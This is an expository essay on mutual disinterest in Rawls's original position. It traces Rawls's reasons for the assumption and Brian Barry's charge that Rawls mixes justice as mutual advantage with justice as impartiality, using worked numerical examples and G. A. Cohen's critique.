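# Mutual disinterest in Rawls's original position: justice as mutual advantage or as impartiality

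## The original position and two ideas of justice

The original position is an imaginary situation in which people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing who in that society they will be. The American philosopher John Rawls based his theory of the just society on it in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, a revised edition of the 1971 book). The choosers, or parties, do not know their own talents, class or aims, and they take no interest in one another's interests. Rawls calls this mutual disinterest, and he assumes it so that his principles will not depend on people being fond of one another.

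The British political theorist Brian Barry thought that Rawls had combined two incompatible theories of justice. In one, justice is a bargain from which everyone gains, while in the other it consists of terms that everyone can accept regardless of their bargaining power. The theories can differ on who should get what, and they differ on why anyone should obey the rules.

### What the parties know and what they want

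Rawls wrote against utilitarianism, the view that a society should aim at the greatest total or average well-being. That aim can require some people to lead worse lives so that others gain more, and Rawls doubted that people who regard one another as equals would agree to it. He asked what they would agree to instead, which places him in the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, although his contract sets up no government. The parties agree on principles for the "basic structure" of society, which consists of its constitution, its economic system (including property law) and the family. People are born into these institutions, and their prospects depend heavily on them.

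The original position is hypothetical. On Rawls's account, a reader can enter it at any moment by arguing for principles under the restrictions that bind the parties. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract binds no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that Rawls never meant the device to create obligations, and that it instead helps people discover what their convictions about fairness already commit them to.

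The most important restriction is the veil of ignorance. Behind it, the parties do not know their class, wealth, intelligence, strength, religion or plan of life, or even whether they enjoy taking risks. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to, though they do know general facts about economics, politics and human psychology. Rawls illustrates the veil's purpose with the example of taxes. A man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Behind the veil, neither man knows his wealth, so neither has a reason to make his proposal.

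The parties also cannot bargain in the ordinary way, because a party who held out for better terms could not tell which terms would be better for him. Since all the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, an argument that convinces one convinces them all. Rawls concludes that one can study the agreement by studying a single party picked at random.

Since the parties do not know their own aims, they need some other basis for choosing, and Rawls gives them a list of primary goods, things that are useful for almost any plan of life. These are basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, the powers that come with an office or a profession, money and property, and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that let people feel secure in their standing as citizens. Each party tries to secure as many of these goods as possible. According to the Internet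 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, critics soon described ways of life in which one or another of these goods is useless. Rawls came to define primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, so the list depends less on what people happen to want and more on a moral conception of the citizen.

Mutual disinterest describes how the parties pursue these goods. Each wants as much as it can get and does not care how much the others get. A party will not give up a gain to help others, or to hold them back, since Rawls also stipulates that the parties feel no envy. This does not make them selfish, because once the veil lifts, a party may turn out to have aims that mostly concern other people or God. In his later work Rawls compared the parties to trustees, each of whom must do the best for one client and may not give that client's share to someone else's client.

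### Two principles and the maximin rule

The parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice drawn from the history of philosophy, including utilitarian ones. Rawls argues that they would settle on two principles of his own.

The first principle gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone can enjoy together, including freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, personal property and the protections of the rule of law. The second principle permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Better-rewarded positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This second condition is the difference principle. It allows higher pay for surgeons, for example, only if the worst-off group does better with that pay than under any alternative scheme.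 The basic liberties take priority over everything else, so a society may not give up some of them for a higher income, and fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle.

Parties who care only about their own ends would still choose rules that look after the worst-off, because any of them might be the worst-off. Rawls argues that they would reason by maximin, a decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin is a terrible rule for everyday life, as Rawls's own example shows. Suppose one lottery ticket pays either 0 or 100 and another pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin picks the second ticket. At even odds, the first pays 50 on average and the second about 0.5, so the buyer gives up about 49.5 on average to guarantee at least 0.01. But if the buyer needs exactly that 0.01 to stay alive, the second ticket seems the sensible choice.

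Rawls thinks the original position resembles the life-or-death version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets three conditions for using maximin: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives whose worst outcomes would be unacceptable. The parties choose only once, and their permanent choice sets the background for everything they do later. Under a utilitarian principle, they might have to give up their religion to increase total utility.

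The economist John Harsanyi drew the opposite conclusion from a similar set-up. He argued that a chooser who has no idea who he will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and should therefore choose the society with the highest average well-being. Rawls later put less weight on the missing probabilities and more on the unacceptable outcomes. That answer is good where freedom of conscience is at stake but weaker for the difference principle, because a rival scheme could guarantee the liberties and fair opportunity first and then maximise average well-being, and its worst outcomes would be much easier to accept. Rawls more or less conceded the point in his preface to the revised edition, writing that the case for the difference principle is unlikely ever to have the force of the case for the principles that come before it.

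### The circumstances of justice

People need principles of justice only under certain conditions. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume described these conditions, and Rawls adopted his description almost unchanged, calling them the "circumstances of justice".

One condition is moderate scarcity. If goods were abundant enough, people would not need schemes of cooperation, and if life were harsh enough, those schemes would collapse. Another is limited generosity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that people who cared equally about everyone's welfare would have no use for property or personal rights, since each would willingly give way whenever someone else stood to gain more. Rawls adds that conflict does not require selfishness. Saints who shared one religious ideal would have no disputes about justice, but saints with different ideals can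 oppose one another as bitterly as anybody.

The remaining condition is rough equality of power. People are similar enough in body and mind that no one can dominate the rest, and everyone is vulnerable to the combined force of others. Rough equality explains why the strong have to come to terms with the weak, whereas scarcity and limited generosity explain why people quarrel over shares. Someone who sees justice as a bargain therefore needs this condition more than someone who does not.

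### Barry's two kinds of theory

Barry (1936–2009) studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and taught at universities including Essex, Chicago, the London School of Economics and Columbia. In *Brian Michael Barry*, a British Academy memoir, Albert Weale (2010) ranks him as the leading European normative political theorist of his generation. Barry wrote the first book-length critique of Rawls, *The Liberal Theory of Justice* (1973). He returned to Rawls in a treatise on social justice and finished two of its volumes, *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995).

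Barry, in *Theories of Justice*, divided accounts of justice into two kinds, mutual advantage and impartiality, though Weale notes that Barry found elements of both in Hume and in Rawls. The two kinds differ in their criterion for what makes a rule just and in the motive they propose for complying with it. Gerry Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains that Barry also required the criterion and motive to fit together. A theory is inconsistent if people with the proposed motive would have no steady reason to keep the rules that meet the criterion.

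Barry called one view of justice "justice as mutual advantage". On this view, a rule is just if each party, given the power and assets it actually has, gains from the rule compared with having no agreement, and people comply because doing so serves their own ends. The view descends from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for whom the chief gain was escape from violent death, but a defender can count the fulfilment of any of a person's aims as an advantage, including unselfish ones.

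Much then depends on the baseline, the situation against which one measures the gains. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gave a famous illustration in a 1955 lecture. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and they have to divide up the evenings. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather have silence than both at once. Failing to agree therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought this reasoning had clearly gone wrong. He objected that theories of bargaining take people's preferences and circumstances as given, and that Braithwaite lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Rawls designed the original position to provide one.

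Under justice as impartiality, a rule is just if people can justify it to everyone, whatever anyone's bargaining power. They comply because they want to live on terms they can defend to others. Barry took his test from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A principle fails if someone seeking terms that all could accept could reasonably reject it. This version has no veil of ignorance, so, as Cross explains, Barry's choosers know their talents, their position and their idea of a good life, and the requirement to be reasonable stops the strong from exploiting their strength.

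Jonathan Wolff, one of the critics whom Cross discusses, thought it arbitrary of Barry to demand that a theory of justice supply a motive. Cross answers on Barry's behalf that people expect justice to take them beyond their self-interest, which a criterion that moved nobody could not do. Wolff still has a point, since a rule does not obviously stop being just when people lose the will to keep it. Kai Nielsen separates the question of what justice is from the question of what motivates people to be just more sharply than Barry did. In his view, appeals to mutual advantage cannot show what justice is, and at best they offer a motive to a rational amoralist, a clear-headed person with no moral concern. Even if Nielsen is wrong, it helps to keep criterion and motive apart because they can have different sources. For example, a person might keep a bargain out of fairness when breaking it would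 benefit them.

The criteria give different results in a simple case with two people, A, who is strong, and B, who is weak. The figures show what each ends up with, in some common unit such as income. If A and B agree, only three arrangements are possible.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 50 | 10 |
| X | 90 | 25 |
| Y | 72 | 40 |
| Z | 45 | 45 |

Under Z, A gets 5 less than with no agreement.

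## Why Rawls makes the parties mutually disinterested

A will refuse Z if he knows that he is A, since he does better with no agreement. He might accept Z if he cared enough about B. He might also accept it without caring about B if he did not know which of the two he was, because under Z neither gets less than 45. Rawls built his theory on this ignorance rather than on concern for others. He had begun working towards that choice more than a decade before *A Theory of Justice* appeared.

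### The 1958 procedure

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) began with a society that already has working institutions. Its members are "mutually self-interested", meaning that they normally support those institutions because they expect to gain from them. They may be devoted to their own families or churches, in which case the self-interest is between these groups. They know their interests and can stick to a plan, and they do not much mind others having more unless they think the difference unjust or pointless. None of them is strong enough to dominate the rest.

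Rawls supposes that these people sometimes complain about their institutions and have a procedure for dealing with complaints. Before they hear any complaint, they must settle the principles for judging all of them. Each person proposes the principles by which he wants his own complaints judged, knowing that the same principles will apply to everyone else's complaints and will bind him later, in circumstances he cannot foresee.

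Suppose a landowner wants a principle under which complaints about high rents never count. It suits him now, but would leave him without a remedy if he lost his land and had to rent, so he has a reason to propose something more general. Rawls says that each person will end up with the restrictions he would keep in mind if his enemy were to assign him his place.

Such people, he thought, would start from equality, since nobody can win special advantages for himself. They would then allow inequalities that benefit everyone, as long as the better positions are open to all. If higher rewards draw out better efforts, each person can treat what he gives up by departing from equality as an investment that will pay him back. This rule is looser than the later difference principle because it requires only that everyone gain. Rawls claimed only that the principles could have this sort of background,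 not that he had proved such people would choose them.

The people's self-interest represents the situations in which questions of justice come up, where people press claims on one another, and the procedure represents morality. Having a morality is like having made a commitment in advance, because a person must acknowledge moral principles even when they work against him. Rawls remarks that if a man's moral judgments always matched his interests, one could suspect that he had no morality at all.

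Rawls admitted that his account resembled a much older one, which Plato gave to Glaucon in the *Republic* and Hobbes developed. On that view, justice is a pact among egoists of roughly equal strength, and it lasts only as long as the balance of power does. Rawls replied that he was not offering a general theory of human motives, and that the people in his account agree on standards for judging institutions rather than picking strategies to suit their positions, as players do in game theory. To show the difference, he altered Braithwaite's example of the two musicians. In his version, Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays sonatas on the violin. Braithwaite's analysis would then let Matthew play whenever he likes, and Rawls denied that this could be fair.

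However, the 1958 procedure relies heavily on the parties' uncertainty about their futures. The landowner has to be careful only if he might lose his land. If his family has held it for three centuries and the law protects it, he can propose a rule that favours landowners and expect never to regret it. The rough equality of power does not prevent this, since people can be equally strong and still predict quite well who will be rich. The veil of ignorance solves the problem by keeping the landowner from knowing that he owns any land.

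### Disinterest without egoism

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that mutual disinterest makes the parties egoists. He uses "egoist" for someone with aims of a particular kind, such as wealth, prestige or domination. But a person's aims need not be about that person. A woman who has devoted her life to a famine charity aims to help other people, and she may press the charity's claim to public money as hard as any businessman presses his.

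Rawls seems to have worried about the wording. In the revised edition, he dropped the phrase about taking no interest in one another's interests from the section on the circumstances of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he was perhaps answering critics who thought the parties self-interested. That section now describes parties who are unwilling to sacrifice their interests to the others, which is close to what he had written in 1958. The phrase remains in the first chapter and in the section on the parties' rationality, although the Encyclopedia says he dropped it from the revised edition.

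The two phrases differ in meaning, because someone who cares moderately about his neighbours can still refuse to sacrifice his interests to theirs. Rawls needs the stronger phrase, since he also says that the parties do not try to benefit or injure one another. He compares them to players who want as high a score as possible and do not care whether their opponents score high or low.

Mutual disinterest excludes envy as well as affection. Real people do feel envy, so Rawls divides his argument into two parts. He first derives the principles by assuming that the parties feel none, partly because he thinks envy tends to make everyone worse off. He then asks whether a society that followed these principles would produce enough envy to undermine them, and argues that it would not.

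The parties do have a capacity for a sense of justice, and they all know this about one another, so they are assured that everyone will keep the agreement. They do not use any particular idea of justice to make the choice, because that would assume the answer they are supposed to find.

Rawls's comparison with trustees makes the parties' indifference to one another easier to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to two later books, *Political Liberalism* and *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, in which the parties represent citizens. Suppose a trustee manages money for a child and learns that another trustee's ward needs it more. She may give away much of her own income, but she would fail in her duty if she gave away the child's money. Her refusal to do so would not show that she or the child is selfish.

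Given this comparison, the critic's main question is why each citizen should have a representative who looks after that citizen alone, not whether the parties are unpleasant people. Rawls answers that citizens lead separate lives, so one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

### Why the parties are not benevolent

Rawls did not want to assume that the parties wish one another well, because the original position is supposed to rest on conditions that people widely accept. Principles that disinterested parties can agree on will also be able to settle deeper conflicts.

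Freedom of conscience is Rawls's clearest case. The parties must allow that their religions may be bitterly opposed, and no party knows which religion it has or whether that religion is in the majority. Each therefore has a reason to choose equal liberty, even if it turns out to despise every other faith. If Rawls had assumed that the parties respected one another's beliefs, their agreement would have been easier to reach but less impressive.

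Rawls calls such conditions weak, meaning that the assumption of mutual disinterest "asks little of the parties". That is true, but the word can mislead. In logic, one premise is weaker than another if it rules out less, so whatever follows from the weaker premise also follows from the stronger one. Mutual disinterest is not weaker than benevolence in this sense, because the two are incompatible. The assumption also affects the result, since Rawls himself argues that perfectly benevolent parties would choose different principles.

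Rawls's second objection to benevolence is that it leaves unclear what the parties would agree on. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry held that the right policy is the one people would agree on after reflection if they knew all the relevant facts and cared about one another's interests. Rawls objected that Perry didn't specify precisely what these people would agree on. To work that out, one would at least have to know how strong their benevolence was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no clear answer to whether a party should care half as much about other people's good as about its own, or a fifth as much.

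The example of A and B shows how much can depend on this. Suppose B chooses among X, Y and Z and wants the highest total of his own income plus some fraction of A's. The table gives the totals.

| Weight B gives to A's income | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 34 | 47.2 | 49.5 |
| One half | 70 | 76 | 67.5 |
| The same as his own | 115 | 112 | 90 |

If B is slightly benevolent, he chooses Z, and if he is more benevolent, he chooses Y. If he cares about A as much as about himself, he chooses X, which gives him the least income of the three options. Nobody can work out how much weight B should give A's interests just by thinking about what benevolence is.

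One could fix the weight the parties give to others' interests by making them perfect altruists, who count everyone equally. Rawls approaches this idea through the impartial sympathetic spectator, an imaginary observer he takes from Hume and Adam Smith. The spectator knows everything relevant about everyone. He imagines himself in each person's place in turn and feels something of that person's pleasures and pains. His approval of a society depends on the balance of these feelings, so one person's pleasure can cancel another's pain. He therefore approves of the society with the greatest total happiness, and parties who shared his desires would choose classical utilitarianism.

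Rawls rejected this because the spectator merges many people's desires into a single system, as though they belonged to one person. A man may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache, but it does not follow that he may impose that pain on Jones to spare Robinson the toothache. In Rawls's view, utilitarians had confused treating people impartially with ignoring that they are different people.

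Perfect altruists would also have nothing to vote on, because each wants only what the others want. Someone must want something for its own sake before an altruist can help to bring it about. Rawls finds a similar difficulty in ordinary love. A mother who loves two children equally wants each of them to do well, but if both need the same sum of money, loving them equally does not settle how she should divide it.

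Rawls looked for a kind of benevolence that keeps people distinct. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and imagined someone who knows he will split into all the members of a society, each with a separate life, and who loves them all as he loves himself. Rawls conceded that it is unclear what this person would choose, though he thought the two principles a more plausible choice than maximizing total happiness. He concluded that people who love mankind need principles of justice to tell them what to do when the interests of those they love conflict, so he had nothing to gain by making the parties benevolent.

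This conclusion seems too quick. Like the person who is about to split, disinterested parties do not reach an answer easily. Harsanyi's choosers also did not know who they were, and he thought they would pick the highest average well-being. Rawls needs further arguments about risk and unacceptable outcomes to get from disinterest to his two principles. Disinterest removes one unknown, since nobody has to decide how benevolent the parties are, but it does not produce a determinate result by itself.

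Rawls also thought the parties did not need to be benevolent. A party who might turn out to be anyone has to consider how everyone fares, so he argued that the veil and mutual disinterest together achieve "much the same purpose as benevolence". That claim is open to challenge. He also thought this combination was much simpler than assuming benevolence and full knowledge.

Rawls gave a similar reason for not deriving the principles of justice directly from respect for persons or human dignity. People need to know what respect requires before they can derive anything from it, and he thought they could not know this without a conception of justice.

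Near the end of *A Theory of Justice*, however, Rawls considers giving the parties moral beliefs, such as the belief that nobody should profit from advantages they did not earn. He sees no reason in principle why such versions of the original position should be less convincing than his own, and he thinks some of them would support the difference principle. He leaves moral motives out partly for clarity. The moral assumptions then appear separately, in the veil of ignorance and in formal requirements such as the rule that principles must be general and public, so a reader can see where each one enters the argument.

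### Parties, citizens and readers

Some readers may still suspect that a theory with disinterested parties is egoistic, as Schopenhauer suspected of Kant's ethics. Rawls answers that these readers have confused the parties with the citizens who would live under the principles.

The parties are hypothetical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Rawls simply stipulates their motives, so these are not a finding about human beings. When he says that the parties would choose a principle, he means that choosing it would be rational for anyone who fitted his description of them.

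Citizens know who they are, so a member of a large religious majority knows that his side could probably suppress the others, and he may be tempted to do so. If he has a sense of justice, which Rawls describes as a normally effective desire to act on the principles of justice, he will respect the others' freedom even though he could get away with denying it. Mutual disinterest does not describe him and affects him only indirectly, because it helps determine which principles the parties choose, and he then grows up under institutions that follow those principles.

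The parties have to take citizens' motives into account, and they must not make an agreement that they could keep only with great difficulty. They have a reason not to choose a principle if people would never come to want to act on it, even in a society whose institutions followed it. A party can therefore reason about the sense of justice as a fact about human beings without being motivated by it.

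The reader who uses the original position is neither a party nor a citizen of a perfectly just society. His own attachments may distort his reasoning when he tries to argue as a party would. Rawls treats this as a problem about how well people can play the role. It does not alter what the parties would choose.

Mutual disinterest gives the reader no reason to take the original position seriously. For that, Rawls appeals to convictions about fairness that the reader already holds or could be persuaded to hold. A reader who approves of the veil of ignorance because he thinks it wrong to design rules around one's own wealth has a moral reason for doing so. He takes up the argument because he cares about fairness, even if he reasons within it as a disinterested party.

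### The statements of 1980 and 1985

In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls (1980) set out to explain the Kantian roots of his theory more clearly. According to the commentary *Rawls on Autonomy* (2013), the first of its three lectures is about the distinction between rational and full autonomy. The parties have only rational autonomy, meaning that they work out how best to advance the interests they represent without relying on any prior principle of justice. Citizens have full autonomy because they also accept fair terms of cooperation and act on them.

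For Rawls, the rational concerns a person's own good, and the reasonable concerns what people owe one another. He says that "the Reasonable frames the Rational", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as rational choice under moral constraints. The parties are rational when they try to secure as many primary goods as they can, but they do not choose the conditions under which they do this. Rawls sets those conditions for the sake of fairness. A party could not lift the veil of ignorance to look for an advantage, even if doing so would be rational.

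Rawls's later account of primary goods rests on a moral conception of the citizen, and this conception also changed the parties' aims. They now want to protect two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. This gives them stronger reasons to put the basic liberties first. But more of the conclusion now depends on how the parties are described, so the argument is less persuasive to anyone who does not already think of citizens this way.

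In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called the theory of justice a part, perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice. A reader could easily take this to mean that he hoped to derive justice from prudence alone. He withdrew the description as a mistake in *Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical* (1985), explaining that he used rational choice only to describe how the parties deliberate, and only under reasonable conditions. The original sentence still appears in the 1999 edition, whose text dates from revisions he made in 1975.

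The correction fits most of what Rawls had written before. In 1958 he described his procedure as a set of constraints that bring self-interested people "to act reasonably", and in *A Theory of Justice* he stated explicitly that the original position includes moral features and must do so. The sentence about rational choice was the exception. Without it, Rawls no longer appears to promise that someone with no moral commitments could reason from self-interest to the two principles.

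## Barry's charge that Rawls combines two theories

Barry published the first book on *A Theory of Justice* in 1973, before Rawls withdrew his sentence about rational choice. Rawls had written that the principles of justice are the ones that "free and rational persons concerned to further their own interests" would accept from a position of equality. Barry took this description literally and asked what such people would choose. He developed his objections over the next two decades and set out the full accusation that Rawls combines two theories in 1989.

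### The critique of 1973

Barry (1973) gave six chapters of *The Liberal Theory of Justice* to Rawls's two principles and to the claim that people who lack information about themselves would choose them. His best-known objection, which concerns maximin, is that self-interested people behind the veil would prefer a modified rule of maximising average well-being to the difference principle. *Barry, Brian* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, calls this argument plausible. According to the entry, Barry also got Rawls's derivation of maximin wrong, though he wrote before Rawls had published his second thoughts about it.

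Barry also denied that the parties' preferences could by themselves give the basic liberties priority over income. According to Weale, Barry thought Rawls needed an account of when liberty and prosperity go together. If elections and a free press usually help a country grow rich, its citizens give up little by putting liberty first. But they give up a great deal if their country is poor and could double its food supply only by suspending elections for ten years. The veil hides how poor the parties' society is, so they cannot tell how much they would be giving up.

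These objections drew on a distinction from Barry's *Political Argument* (1965). A want-regarding argument takes people's wants as given and favours policies that satisfy them, perhaps with some rule about who gets how much. An ideal-regarding argument treats some state of society as good regardless of what people want. One can oppose racial discrimination on the want-regarding ground that a person's colour should not affect his chance of getting what he wants. Someone who thinks it good in itself for the races to live together in one community is making an ideal-regarding argument.

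Barry classed Rawls's theory as want-regarding. Weale thinks this contradicts Rawls's wording but fits the spirit of one strand of his theory. Rawls had an ideal, a society of free and equal citizens, but the parties choose their principles by working out how to get the primary goods each of them wants, not because they admire that ideal. On Barry's reading, Rawls was trying to derive an ideal from wants.

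A reviewer of Barry's 1989 book in the London Review of Books put this failure at the centre of the case against Rawls, and added that Rawls himself seemed to have recognised it by 1980, when he gave the parties an interest in developing a sense of justice. That change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the parties are still reasoning from their own wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they want a sense of justice because other people avoid anyone who lacks one, and such a person misses the benefits of cooperation. The ideal comes in earlier, when Rawls decides to describe citizens as people with these moral powers.

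Weale finds the core of Barry's 1973 book in its eleventh chapter, where Barry accused Rawls of confusing what is rational for an individual with what is rational for a society. One familiar mistake of this sort is to forget about free riders. Everyone is better off if all pay their taxes, but it does not follow that each person is better off paying. Barry thought Rawls had made the reverse mistake by inferring what is good for all from what is good for each. In a poor society it is better to be rich than poor, but it does not follow that being rich is better in a rich society than in a poor one, because affluence also brings noise and uses up resources. Barry argued that mutual disinterest encourages this mistake because it leaves out relations between people, such as altruism and envy, that may matter to judgments about justice.

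Rawls can partly answer this, because a disinterested party will have to live in the society whose principles it chooses and so has to count the noise too. The parties also want the social bases of self-respect, which depend on how citizens treat one another. Each party can count these relations only for how they affect its own life, and Barry might have replied that a friendly society is better than a suspicious one even if nobody's plans go better in it. But Weale says Barry himself valued social relations for what they contribute to individual experience. If so, a well-informed party could consider most of what Barry accused Rawls of leaving out, and his doubts about maximin were the more damaging part of the book.

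Barry could make this critique without sorting theories of justice into two kinds. The critique also seemed to lead him away from contract theories altogether, since they begin with individual choices. By 1989, however, he had adopted the approach of asking what people would agree to in an imagined situation. He now disagreed with Rawls about which situation to imagine and which motive to attribute to the people in it.

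### Two theories in Hume and in Rawls

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry discussed Hume before Rawls, and he claimed that each of them held two theories at once.

Hume's account of property belongs to justice as mutual advantage. He thinks people should recognise secure possession as giving a title, because everyone gains when possessions are safe. Suppose one man holds a thousand acres and his neighbour holds one. Both do better under a rule against seizing land than if they had to guard their fields. The rule also preserves the inequality between them, and the argument from mutual gain gives nobody a reason to object to that.

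But Hume also thought that people make moral judgments by setting their own interests aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "judicious spectator", who considers how an action affects everyone concerned. Such a spectator might well approve of secure possession, but he might also ask whether the neighbour ought to have more than one acre. Two landholders bargaining over security have no reason to raise that question.

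Barry found the same pair of arguments in Rawls. He traced the circumstances of justice to mutual advantage, along with the description of society as "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage" near the start of Rawls's book. He traced the veil of ignorance to impartiality. According to a reviewer in the London Review of Books, Barry thought the argument from advantage had attracted Rawls because it promised a determinate result. Rawls kept the circumstances of justice when he introduced the veil, although the reviewer says he abandoned them. Barry's charge depends on his having kept them, since otherwise *A Theory of Justice* would contain much less of the older theory.

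### The argument of 1989

Barry argues by elimination, which the case of A and B can illustrate. Without an agreement, A gets 50 and B gets 10. The arrangements open to them are X (90 for A, 25 for B), Y (72 for A, 40 for B) and Z (45 each).

Suppose first that both men know who they are and care only about their own ends. A refuses Z because he does better without it. He prefers X to Y and can hold out for it, since a breakdown leaves him with 50 and B with 10. Bargaining theories differ on where the two will settle. But B has to accept worse terms than he would like, for fear that A will refuse to deal at all, so the inequality in their starting positions carries over into the agreement.

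Now suppose A and B choose behind a veil, with their motive unchanged. If the figures measure well-being, Harsanyi's chooser gives himself an even chance of being either man and compares the averages, which are 57.5 for X, 56 for Y and 45 for Z. He chooses X, which A would have demanded without the veil. That is partly an accident of the numbers. If B got 20 under X instead of 25, X's average would fall to 55 and the chooser would prefer Y, though he would still reject Z.

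The difference principle selects Z, because the worse-off person gets 45 under Z and at most 40 under the others. So people calculating their own advantage do not arrive at Rawls's principle, whether or not they know who they are. The London Review of Books concludes on Barry's behalf that if Rawls's parties still choose it, they cannot only be calculating their own advantage, and Rawls must have assumed justice at the start.

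Barry's conclusion follows only if maximin is a bad rule for someone in that position, because a party who reasons by maximin chooses Z out of concern for himself alone. Rawls's case for maximin is stronger for the basic liberties than for income. If a person can live decently on 25, it is hard to see why a self-interested chooser should give up an even chance of 90 to be sure of 45. Barry's argument therefore succeeds mainly against the difference principle.

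Rawls would also have agreed that he assumed something about justice at the start, since he said openly that the original position has moral features. Barry further complains that if the veil of ignorance already ensures impartiality, Rawls no longer needs the ideas he took from the theory of justice as mutual advantage, and keeping them may harm his own theory. A theorist who thinks of justice as an exchange between people of roughly equal power will struggle to explain what earlier generations owe later ones, who can offer them nothing in return.

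### The difference principle without a bargain

Barry wanted to keep the difference principle. He thought Rawls had a better argument for it, one that needs neither a bargain nor a choice under uncertainty. G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher who rejected the argument, analysed it in detail in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (1995). In his account, the argument goes from equal opportunity to equality, and then from equality to those inequalities that help the worst-off.

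A law that lets anyone become a surgeon is of little use to a child whose school teaches no science, so people who care about opportunity have a reason to make up for bad schools and poor families. Even if they succeed, children born with a talent for surgery will do better than the rest, though they did no more to deserve their talent than other children did to deserve rich parents. If it is wrong for a person's prospects to depend on social luck, it seems equally wrong for them to depend on natural luck. Barry thought that once a society has removed the effects of both, it has no grounds left for giving one person more than another, so true equality of opportunity turns out to be equality of outcome.

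Cohen admits that this may seem strange, since people with the same opportunities can use them differently. One may work long hours for a high income while another goes fishing. He defends Barry's phrase by comparing income and leisure to apples and oranges. People could pick different baskets and still be equal, provided they all had the same baskets to choose from.

Cohen also notices that Barry's version differs from Rawls's. Rawls simply rejects open careers alone because they let arbitrary luck decide people's shares. In Barry's version, as Cohen reconstructs it, someone who accepts open careers already has a reason to take the next step, because he values them for removing some unfair obstacles.

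Equality is only the provisional result. If A will do more work for more pay, two further arrangements become possible.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 45 | 45 |
| V | 95 | 47 |
| W | 70 | 50 |

Moving from Z to either V or W is a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody, and here it benefits both men. It would be odd to insist on Z for the sake of justice to B when B does worse under it. The difference principle selects W over V. Under V, B could complain that another arrangement would give him more without leaving anyone else as badly off as he is. He has no such complaint under W, because no available arrangement would give the worse-off person more.

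Neither step uses the 50 and 10 that the two would get with no agreement. Barry had reached the difference principle by this route, so he could fairly ask "Why Mutual Advantage?", which is the title of the last section of his chapter on the principle.

The answer depends on the baseline. If we measure gains from equality, a separate requirement of mutual advantage adds nothing to the difference principle. The difference principle selects the arrangement with the highest minimum share. The equal arrangement is one of the options, so that minimum cannot be lower than the equal share, and nobody gets less than they would under equality. Mutual advantage could not replace the difference principle either, because V also benefits both men and mutual advantage gives no reason to prefer W over V.

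If one measures gains against what each person would have without an agreement, the requirement does add something, and it can contradict the difference principle. When X, Y and Z are the only options, the difference principle selects Z, which leaves A with 45 instead of the 50 he could have had on his own. Rawls would then have to either let A veto Z or accept that a just arrangement can leave someone worse off than no arrangement. In *Political Liberalism* he settled on equality as the benchmark. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes the passage in which he calls it the appropriate one. That choice avoids the contradiction but leaves little of the bargain that Glaucon and Hobbes had in mind.

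Cohen challenges Barry's derivation by questioning the need for W. If A did the same extra work for equal pay, both men might have 60. That would also be a Pareto improvement on Z, and B would have more than in W. W seems necessary only because A refuses to work harder unless he gets more than B. Cohen concludes that far less inequality is just than Rawls and Barry supposed. His objection also bears on Barry's charge against Rawls, because Barry meant to leave bargaining power out of the derivation, but A still has some since he can withhold his work.

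The two steps also fit together awkwardly. If true equality of opportunity is equality of outcome, a society that moves from Z to W gives up equality of opportunity. Cohen doubts that Barry fully recognized this, because it means that the society Barry calls most just lacks equality of opportunity.

In the derivation, Barry says that a person who does badly can have no complaint, because he would do even worse if others did not do better. Cohen's most telling observation is that this may not be true of the person who complains. Suppose one scheme gives miners 50 and clerks 60, while another gives miners 65 and clerks 48. The difference principle selects the first, because its worst-off group gets 50 rather than 48. But a miner who complains would have had 65 under the second scheme. One can tell him only that somebody else would have been worse off than he is now. Barry had himself warned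 against treating the worst-off as a fixed set of people. Cohen argues that when Barry forgot this warning, he slipped from impartiality, where it does not matter who occupies which position, into the language of a contract, where each signatory wants to know what he gains. So even Barry did not always keep the two theories apart.

### Motive and knowledge

Theories that ask what people would agree to can differ over what motivates the choosers and whether they know who they are. The bargainers in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) pursue their own ends and know their talents and resources. Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers also pursue their own ends but lack this knowledge. Scanlon's choosers know who they are but want terms they can justify to one another. In the table, "self-interest" covers any ends a chooser has, including unselfish ones.

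| Motive | Choosers know who they are | Choosers are behind a veil |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Gauthier | Harsanyi, Rawls |
| Desire for justifiable terms | Scanlon | |

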